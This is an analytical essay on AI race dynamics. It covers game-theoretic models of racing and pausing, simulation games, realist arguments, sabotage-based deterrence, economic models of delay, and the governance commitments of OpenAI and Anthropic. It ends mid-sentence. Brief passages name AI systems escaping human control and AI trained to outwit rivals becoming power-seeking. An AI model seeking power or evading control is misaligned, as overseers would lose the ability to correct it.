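This formula does not depend on how bad losing is, so fear of losing can never by itself create a prisoner's dilemma. But the worse losing is, the surer each side must be that the other will hold back before it does so itself. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, each side must be at least 44 per cent sure that the other will hold back, and if losing is ten times as bad, at least 81 per cent sure. A commenter on the post points out that a leader might value winning enormously, for instance because superintelligence could end ageing.

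Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, reach a similar condition in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They compare the expected gain from racing alone with the harm that both countries suffer if either one races. Suppose that racing alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent, and that coming first is worth 8 more than coming second. The expected gain is then 1.6. If the shared harm is lower than that, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is higher, they are in a trust dilemma. In the model, both countries agree on all these numbers, but Washington and Beijing may not.

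Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish the other later for cheating. But the game ends when someone builds general AI, leaving no later round for punishment. Abraham and colleagues find that restraint can last if the breakthrough is unlikely in any given round and careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint is therefore hardest to maintain when the breakthrough looks close, which is also when it matters most.

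*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how language models play a simplified AI race, uses a similar repeated game as its benchmark. Unsafe moves bring faster progress but may cause a setback for the winner. When the maximum risk of a setback is 10 per cent, the most common strategy in theory is to play unsafely throughout. At 60 per cent, it is to start unsafely and then copy the opponent. Starting safely and then copying becomes the most common strategy only at 90 per cent. These figures are much higher than those in the forum post, probably because a setback is less serious than extinction and affects only the winner.

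### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when two self-interested states would pause work on superintelligence. One state may be ahead, and each decides once whether to pause or race. A state that races gains some speed but has a 15 per cent chance of disaster if it wins, while a state that pauses and still wins has none. They base the 15 per cent figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

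A safe victory is worth 1. A safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at a W of 1 the loser gets nothing. A disaster costs both states C, which can be far greater than the value of winning. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − exp(−r/σ)) × q − 1

where r is the 15 per cent risk, q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires. Another formula gives the higher cost at which a state should pause even if its rival races.

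For two evenly matched states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give the following results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma.
- Above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, because racing is too dangerous even for a state that expects to lose.

A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If W is 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty also makes pausing easier, because extra speed is less likely to decide the race. If W is 1 again and σ is 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2.

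A wide gap between the states can produce a result the paper calls Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. The laggard accepts the risk of racing because it would probably lose otherwise. With σ at 0.1 and a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that racing adds to a state's score, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader still wins safely 62 per cent of the time. The overall chance of disaster is less than 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race, so a leader can reduce the danger by pausing, even without an agreement.

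These results depend heavily on what "pause" means. When both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, but safely, which is closer to careful development than to a ban. Under a real moratorium, nobody would get the prize while it lasted, and the thresholds would be different. The single figure for risk also determines how much speed a state gains by racing. If that risk is 5 per cent instead of 15, evenly matched states need a C of about 2.9 rather than 1.6 before pausing together makes sense.

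Finally, leaders must believe that C is high. Roussel and colleagues think this belief is spreading and cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the founding of government AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Polls are also weak evidence of what officials believe. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

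*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that players race however large the catastrophe would be. A disaster hurts winner and loser alike, so it cancels out when a player compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy first. This reasoning is sound if the player is certain that its rival will go ahead. But if both can refrain, the disaster doesn't cancel out, because mutual restraint avoids it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, takes the more hopeful view that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation. So the disagreement is mostly about whether a state can have good reason to believe that its rival will stop, which depends more on verification than on game theory.

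### Forty-three simulated races

People do not always act as equations predict, and role-playing games offer some evidence of how they do act. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which covers about two years, the teams negotiate, choose up to two policy actions and divide their research effort among technologies that lead to AI powerful enough to transform society. They can keep their actions secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice, including whether the final system is safe.

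In the games, companies nearly always raced one another when all research was public. Theft of AI models and research secrets was among the most common events. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, as Katzke and Futerman would expect. When races led to last-minute negotiations, these usually failed to satisfy both states. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and at least one party usually broke it.

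No team delayed deploying its final system because of an imminent safety concern, although facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Many of the players knew the dangers well. At least 39 games included people working or training in AI development or governance. This fits Olah's view that well-meaning people still follow their incentives. But the players were also trying to win a game whose rules rewarded finishing first, and a reckless deployment had no real-life consequences for them.

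In the games, pausing before anyone could build general AI often led to better outcomes, and so did early cooperation between states. This agrees with the RAND finding that restraint is easier while the prize is still distant. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that such caution may be less realistic.

The games are weak evidence about the real world. The three facilitators who supplied the observations had also designed the game, decided the results of the players' actions and co-written the paper. They had filled in the standard report form for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied largely on memory. No comparison group played under different rules. The game also encouraged some of the behaviour they observed. For example, when teams signed a treaty, the facilitator secretly asked each of them whether it would comply or try to cheat.

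The players were mostly young, well-educated Europeans and Americans. Those who played the Chinese government tended to take safety seriously, which may reflect their own concerns more than Beijing's. The games are better evidence about the players than about those they represented, and they suggest that knowing about the danger is not enough to make someone stop near the end of a race.

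## The realist objection that rival states cannot hold back

Realists argue that players in those simulations kept racing, although they knew the danger, because a government that stops has nobody to protect it if its rival carries on. Real states are in the same position whatever their leaders think of AI, so leaving the race would mean staking their survival on a rival's good behaviour.

### Why fear is enough

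In 1979 the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz built a theory of international politics on states' wish to survive and on anarchy, the lack of any authority above them. John Mearsheimer later put more weight on uncertainty, because a state can see some of a rival's weapons but not its intentions, and a hostile government may replace a friendly one. According to a summary of this "offensive realism" in E-IR, an online publication on international relations, great powers try to survive by gaining as much power as they can. States that want only security therefore end up in conflict over it.

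Anarchy also makes states care about relative gains, meaning who benefits more from a deal. If the United States and China agreed to freeze AI at its present level, both would avoid the risks of going further, but the United States would keep its lead, which gives China a reason to refuse. The United States would have a reason to refuse an agreement that let China catch up first.

The security dilemma makes matters worse, since steps that protect one state tend to endanger others. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether preparations for the two look different. It is worst when attack is easier and the preparations look the same. A state that arms to protect itself then looks like an aggressor, and its neighbours cannot safely wait to learn its intentions.

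The realist objection does not depend on anyone being wicked. Craig (2025) explains that structural realists, the school of Waltz and Mearsheimer, set moral concerns aside because they think such concerns cannot change the outcome. According to Craig, their most basic claim is that anarchy will someday lead to war among the major powers. If that is true, a race can only postpone the war or improve one side's chances in it, and in a nuclear war the better-armed side may not survive either. So even a convinced realist has reason to look for a way out other than racing. Snyder, in *Mearsheimer's World*, called offensive realism a major theoretical advance but thought its pessimism was not fully justified, because Mearsheimer neglects much of what happens between states besides the competition for power.

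### Why AI makes the dilemma worse

AI comes close to the worst of Jervis's combinations. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) gives the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash any computer running OpenBSD. Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations access to Mythos so that they could repair such flaws, but a spy agency would search for them in the same way. Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, also cites an analyst's argument that attackers need one flaw while defenders must find and fix all of them. He thinks the defence may regain the advantage in time.

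Rivals also find it hard to know who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state can count planes and missiles but not AI capability, and that the available tests are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments may therefore disagree about the balance of power and go to war, each expecting to win. One may also not know that the other has broken into its computers.

The stakes are higher still because AI might give one state a decisive strategic advantage. A country that falls behind in warships can build more, but it may never be able to catch up with a rival that has such an advantage. Jervis thought states were more likely to cooperate when they had little to gain by exploiting others and little to lose by being exploited. The prospect of a decisive advantage makes both the possible gain and the possible loss very large.

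Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, found that a state can prove it means no harm without endangering itself only if offence and defence look different and neither has the advantage. He tested the argument on the Anglo-German naval race, Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms control policies. AI at present meets neither condition. From outside, a data centre training a medical model looks much like one training a model for cyberattacks, so a government that wants its rival to believe it has stopped may have to give up something it would want in a conflict.

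### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the opposing case carefully before they attack it. By racing they mean letting the wish to reach artificial general intelligence first drive a state's decisions about frontier AI. A racing state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. The case has four premises:

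- General AI, or something about as powerful, is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it while rivals do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
- A state's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Some rival is racing already or probably will.

Anyone who accepts all four can favour racing without wanting to dominate anybody. Supporters add that general AI would bring cures and economic growth, so the sooner it arrives, the better. They also argue that going slowly does little for safety, because researchers need powerful models to study and perhaps to help with the research. Like supporters of the dominance doctrine, they expect a small lead to widen.

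Leopold Aschenbrenner's version takes the danger most seriously. Rendall and colleagues report his view that the United States should build a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it, spending some months on safety at the critical moment while staying ahead. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. According to Ferguson, Anthropic urged American policymakers in May 2026 to aim for a lead of 12 to 24 months. It calculated that stricter controls on Chinese access to American computing power would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

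A lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to give some of it up, and no team in the simulated races was. Each month used for caution shortens the lead by a month. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires China to let the United States finish without attacking, and then either to accept American terms or to lose a war with losses Americans would accept.

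### Three arguments against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first grant all four premises and argue that racing is still a mistake.

They begin by listing five dangers. Three are war, loss of control and a seizure of power, which Katzke and Futerman also feared. The other two are slower: many smaller disruptions may add up to a collapse, and people may hand over decisions bit by bit until they no longer control their institutions. Solving the technical problem of alignment directly addresses only the risk that a system escapes control, so the racers' hope that research will make the race safe is too narrow.

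The remaining dangers call for laws, treaties and new habits, which take time because legislators have to deliberate and institutions have to adjust. Faster chips do little to speed this up. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

Their last argument concerns safety research. They use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its systems' abilities stay below the level it knows how to handle. Tests can warn a developer before it crosses that level, but the warning helps little if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Racing also leaves less time for study. If it doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it.

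This is the best of the three arguments, because racing could reduce the safety research that the racers themselves rely on. The halving assumes that the amount of research per month stays the same, but a race might attract enough money and people to make up the difference. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the money and people to go into making models more capable instead, which is plausible, but they offer no measurements.

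A more serious gap is that a state faces most of these dangers even if only its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what, replying that no government can be certain of this and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. But governments usually act on suspicion, and they need to know how much suspicion is enough to justify racing. Under the payoffs the two philosophers assign, a state does better by racing if its rival races, though they put little weight on the exact numbers.

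They also question the second premise, arguing that a lead of one generation may not be decisive and that a state may need to be many generations ahead. Rivals can prevent such a lead by stealing the model, training their own on its answers or sabotaging the data centres. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five means being able to withstand a determined attack by a capable state. If China can steal what American companies build, an American sprint also speeds up China's AI development.

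These doubts weaken part of the earlier case against racing. If no lead is decisive, there is less reason to fear world domination or to fight a preventive war. But a leader who wrongly believes a rival's lead would be decisive could still start a war to prevent it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote with the international relations scholar Matthew Rendall in October 2026, reduces the dangers to three: the United States could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. It is more cautious than Katzke and Futerman were about the likelihood of preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and few would attack a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk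 again if a rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

One recommendation is that countries share alignment methods even if they agree on nothing else, since no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because such a device doesn't make a warhead more powerful, while a method that makes a model follow orders reliably also makes it more useful to an army. A government concerned with relative gains would share some of these methods and keep others secret.

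### Whether deregulation buys security

Many governments have concluded from the realist argument that they should drop safety rules to win the AI race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri asks whether this policy would make a country safer even on its supporters' terms. For that to happen, the rules would have to be actually slowing development, dropping them would have to produce a lasting lead, and being first would have to add more security than the loss of safeguards takes away.

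Leads in AI have not lasted long. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. These figures are old, and votes on chat answers are a poor measure of ability in cyberattacks or research. More recently, Anthropic estimated that others would match its Mythos model within six to 18 months. Even that short a lead could be long enough to be decisive if AI starts to speed up AI research, so this evidence will not persuade someone who expects that to happen.

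Abiri's evidence that regulation need not slow developers is weaker. Most of it comes from other industries. The median time for an American drug review fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. This shows that reform can speed up a regulator, but not that regulated companies move as fast as unregulated ones. To rebut the idea that Chinese developers face no rules, he mentions that a mandatory security assessment held back Baidu's chatbot Ernie for about six months. Most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, but Ernie's delay was as long as some estimates of the whole American lead.

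He is more convincing about the dangers of having no safeguards. A country that requires labels on synthetic media or checks on DNA orders protects itself against criminals and foreign agents, who can use its own models against it. Ferguson notes that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have already used Claude for cyberattacks. But a realist can accept all this and still want to race, because a government can strictly regulate the use of AI while pushing its laboratories towards superintelligence.

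### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, disputes the fourth premise of the case for racing, that a rival is racing or soon will be. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, but it also helps companies that want lighter rules. OpenAI, for instance, cited the race with China when it argued against restrictions on the use of copyrighted material.

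Several facts support him. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that many frontier models were open-weight. States in an all-out race would probably have stopped researchers from moving and developers from releasing model weights. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its export controls, allowing Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo argues that the companies developing China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military.

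Chinese leaders do use the language of competition, as Abiri documents. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged them to master advanced chips and basic software. Gao Wen, a prominent computer scientist, described AI in the *People's Daily* as a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". When Beijing issued rules for generative AI in 2023, it dropped the draft's general licensing requirement, apparently to help its companies.

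This evidence shows that Americans did not invent the whole rivalry. It does not show that China is racing to superintelligence, because a government could say all these things with only chips, factories and hospital software in mind. Xi's insistence on Chinese-made chips is also partly a response to the American export controls that began in October 2022. But Beijing makes its decisions in private, so its silence about superintelligence is weak evidence that it has no such plans. The fact that the developers are civilian doesn't settle much either. Anthropic is also civilian, and American forces used Claude to analyse data during their operations in Iran.

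Triolo thinks the greater danger is what each government believes about the other. If Beijing concluded that American companies were close to general AI and needed Taiwanese chips to get there, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have. Realists can reply that this is the security dilemma at work. But if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China is not racing to superintelligence, that still counts against the strongest form of their objection, because the United States and China have lived under anarchy all along and anarchy alone has not made China race. Governments would then have some room to avoid such a race, at least until one of them convinces the other that the race has begun.

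### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people accept the realist account of fear but want to use that fear to stop the race. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate.

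Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a deterrence plan in which a state that sees a rival heading for superintelligence has reason to disable the project, because it fears both a rival with a decisive advantage and an AI that nobody controls. It can start with covert sabotage, escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Every state knows that its rivals can do this, so none starts a project that it expects them to disable. The plan doesn't require states to trust each other, and threatening a data centre takes far fewer resources than winning a race. It fits defensive realism, the view that states want enough power to be safe rather than as much as they can get.

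The main difficulties are these:

- **Hidden progress.** A large data centre is a visible target, but better algorithms are not. As training becomes cheaper and easier to spread over many sites, states will have less to aim at. Deterrence may delay superintelligence but probably cannot prevent it for good.
- **Escalation.** If developers protect their computers well enough to defeat sabotage and cyberattacks, only missiles remain. A state might then fire on a nuclear power because it wrongly believed that a particular building contained a dangerous project.
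- **Shared beliefs.** The threat deters only governments that already believe rivals would carry it out. One that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will not expect anyone to risk a war over it.
- **The AI itself.** States may train systems to police and outwit their rivals, which could encourage the very power-seeking that makes AI dangerous.

The plan also needs a line that everyone can recognise. Nuclear powers can usually tell when another country has tested a bomb, but a training run gives no such signal, and ordinary commercial models keep approaching whatever line the states choose. Supporters could reply that a race also risks nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree, and cannot say whether that risk is greater than the plan's. They consider deterrence most useful as an emergency measure, when there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is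 close. A delay could then give researchers and diplomats time to work, but both governments would also be most frightened at that point and most likely to misread each other.

### Realists for arms control

Ferguson starts from the same fears but argues that the United States should seek détente, a deliberate easing of tension, because its lead in AI may provoke China into acting first. His argument does not rely on goodwill. His model is Henry Kissinger, who practised balance-of-power politics and also negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union.

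He compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. China lacks the most advanced chips and, when he wrote in June 2026, had nothing to match Mythos. Xi could reasonably fear a crippling cyberattack and decide that waiting only increases the danger. The obvious countermove is to gain control of Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might be able to do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on goods entering Taiwan and challenging the United States to resist.

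Ferguson doubts that the United States could sustain the contest. It has spent more on interest payments than on defence since 2024, and it used up large stocks of munitions in the war with Iran without reopening the Strait of Hormuz. He therefore wants the two countries to use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop models as powerful as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers did with the bomb in the late 1960s. Each would gain security against third parties, so the agreement is easier to defend in realist terms than a general appeal for restraint.

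Ferguson's proposal has a problem with relative gains, which his own historical account illustrates. The Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits on its arsenal until it had caught up with the United States. Ferguson argues that China should negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. But a Chinese leader who fears American power may be just as afraid of signing an agreement that makes the American lead permanent. To win him over, Washington would have to offer something substantial, such as access to chips, which Anthropic and many American officials most want to withhold.

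Ferguson also cannot show that Xi is thinking this way. He infers it from China's position and his view of how Marxist-Leninist leaders reason. Détente would be less urgent if he is wrong about the danger of a first strike, but if he is right, American self-restraint could still help prevent a war, as he believes it did under President Truman. Truman's restraint did not end the nuclear race, however, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

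## The economic objection that holding back costs too much

Holding back could hurt the public and companies as well as governments. Competition brings cheaper and better products, so a delay could lower people's incomes and postpone cures that would save lives. A company that slows down alone may also lose customers, staff and capital to companies that don't. These are separate objections, because a delay could be good for humanity overall and still ruin the company that tries it.

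### What delay costs society

Most of the expected benefits of AI don't depend on who builds it. Competition adds to them because a company without rivals can charge more and improve its products more slowly. A limit on all developers would still let them compete on price, but the public would have to wait for the benefits of stronger models.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs such benefits against the risk of human extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his first model, a society decides for how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. If people survive, they keep the higher consumption for good. Running the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

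δ × v(c) ≤ g

where c is yearly consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by c. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000, so v(c) is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar does less for them. Society should stop when v(c) reaches g / δ.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, five times the usual American rate. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, g / δ is 10, and society should run the AI until v(c) has risen from 6 to 10. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, g / δ is 5, and society should not start, because v(c) is already 6.

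How long v(c) takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, doubling people's consumption adds the same amount to their well-being whether they are rich or poor. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction. When γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer, and accept a 4 per cent chance of extinction. When γ is 3, the risk worth taking falls to 2 per cent. The acceptable risk is lower in these cases because well-being has a ceiling at any γ above 1, however much people consume. When γ is 2, the average American is already at six sevenths of that ceiling, by Jones's numbers.

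In his second model, society takes a single risk when it adopts AI. AI then permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent or, in the extreme case, makes consumption infinite at once. It may also cut the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
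|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, while longer lives justify a large one. The ceiling on well-being limits the value of extra consumption, but a lower death rate, like a lower risk of extinction, makes people more likely to stay alive. The case for haste is therefore much stronger when it rests on medicine than on wealth. Giving future generations more weight widens the gap. In one such calculation, with infinite consumption and a γ of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent without medical gains and rises from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent with them.

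### The price of waiting

Jones compares using AI with never using it, but many people who want restraint only want to wait until AI is safer. He acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still fall. A small extension of his second model shows how far the risk must fall to justify waiting. Suppose γ is 2, the risk today is 10 per cent, and AI would bring 10 per cent growth and halve the death rate. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 9.5 per cent, and waiting ten years if it lowers the risk to about 5 per cent.

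In a world of eight billion people, if AI halved a death rate of 1 per cent, it would save 40 million lives a year. Half a percentage point of extinction risk also amounts to 40 million expected deaths. To break even, each year of delay would therefore have to reduce extinction risk by about half a percentage point, and nobody knows whether it would. Delay might reduce the risk by much more if researchers used the time to learn to control the systems, or not at all if a less careful rival caught up.

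Others have revised the model in a similar direction. The forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of a pause. Its author reported in August 2025 that, once a coding error was corrected, some pause was the best choice in certain cases. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) replaces the fixed yearly risk with one that builds up as consumption grows, so growing four times as fast halves the expected time until extinction. In that model, society should tolerate very little risk when the curvature is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to pace AI when the productivity of safety work is uncertain.

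In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) considers spending on safety, which his first paper had left out. The values in that first paper already suggest that spending a lot is justified. Jones valued the life of a typical 40-year-old American at about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to that person, or two and a half years' consumption. A delay that cost every American a few per cent of income would be cheap by comparison, provided it worked.

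All these results depend on risks that nobody can measure, and Jones calls his own figures of 1 and 2 per cent "completely made up". He also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. If extinction is worse than that, the acceptable risk is lower than his table shows. But he also points out that people in poor countries have more to gain from growth and might reasonably accept more risk than rich people would.

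A larger problem is that Jones's model has one planner who decides for everyone, while in reality a handful of companies make the decisions. Their owners collect much of the gain but bear only their own share of a catastrophe. Even if everyone agreed that society should wait, each company would still have to consider what it would lose by waiting.

### What restraint costs a single company

A company that stops training new models can go on selling its old ones, so its revenue would not disappear immediately. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing for its share offering, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. But its computing commitments come to more than $100 billion a year until the end of 2030, and its revenue at the October rate would not cover that, even before salaries. Anthropic could probably afford a pause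 of some months, and it might rent out computing capacity it didn't need. A pause of several years would be very hard unless sales kept growing.

Customers notice when a company falls behind. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45 per cent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz considers that growth disappointing and connects it with a period when users disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. The slip cost Anthropic some growth, but its revenue still rose quickly. A deliberate year-long pause could do far more damage, but no leading company has tried one alone, so the cost is unknown.

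Investors are quicker to react. In September 2026 the heads of the leading American companies called for slower development, and AI stocks fell that week. The former Treasury official Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering, but a company can postpone a share sale without slowing the training of its models.

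Several AI companies have adopted unusual ownership and control rules to resist competitive pressure. Their experience is the best available test of whether a company can bind itself to hold back.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage before artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

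The promise was meant to counter race dynamics, but it had weaknesses from the start. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close that rival was to success. A company that has spent billions to get ahead has a strong incentive to conclude that its rivals are careless or far from success. In the next paragraph of the charter, OpenAI also said it had to stay at the cutting edge to have any influence, which gave it a reason to keep racing.

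OpenAI had two further safeguards. The first was a cap on investors' returns, set at 100 times their investment when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the cap would reduce the temptation to pursue profit without limit and deploy something catastrophically dangerous. The second was a nonprofit board that fully controlled the business and had no duty to maximise profit.

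In November 2023 that board dismissed Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, recounts that nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated Altman. The safety-minded directors lost their seats, and prominent safety researchers later left to start competing companies.

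In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) compare this with the only earlier case they found of a company whose self-appointed guardians could overrule investors. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever overrode the board by giving the partner the permanent right to sell in Israel and the territories it controls. Fried thinks the directors of both companies achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

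OpenAI's directors had all the legal authority they needed, but they could not make employees stay when another company was ready to hire them all. This supports the claim that a company that holds back will lose staff, but only indirectly, because the directors had dismissed a popular chief executive, Sam Altman, and had not asked anyone to slow down. Former directors have since testified that Altman misled them, so the dispute was also about honesty. The same employees might have accepted a pause if Altman had proposed it.

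In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its owners' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints every director, and its safety committee can veto decisions on safety. Fried doubts that this will restrain the company much, because Altman chose the company's current board and nearly every Foundation director also sits on it. During the restructuring OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, as Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Fried doesn't think the deletion matters much, since state attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety.

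Euronews (2026) reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its promise to stop competing and would no longer step aside for a safety-minded rival. Altman had written that month that general AI has a "ring of power" which "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy was to share the technology widely so that nobody had the ring. Sharing the technology addresses the fear that one company will dominate the others, but it does nothing to slow them down, which the old promise was meant to do.

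### Anthropic's race to the top

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously. They hoped to start a "race to the top", in which one company shows its rivals that building AI carefully can be profitable. Customers, recruits and legislators then begin to expect the same care from everyone, and the rivals have to compete on safety too. If this works, competition itself produces restraint, so nobody needs to end it.

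The theory has had some success. Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, promising to pause if its models approached a dangerous level of ability before it had adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the governance researchers at GovAI, says that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. So a voluntary practice can spread and become rules that bind competitors.

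Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, saying it could no longer commit to such measures alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the most careless would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of competition it expected, before a rival had forced the choice. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted one executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

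What remains depends on the competitors. In two situations, Anthropic still promised to delay highly capable models if necessary:

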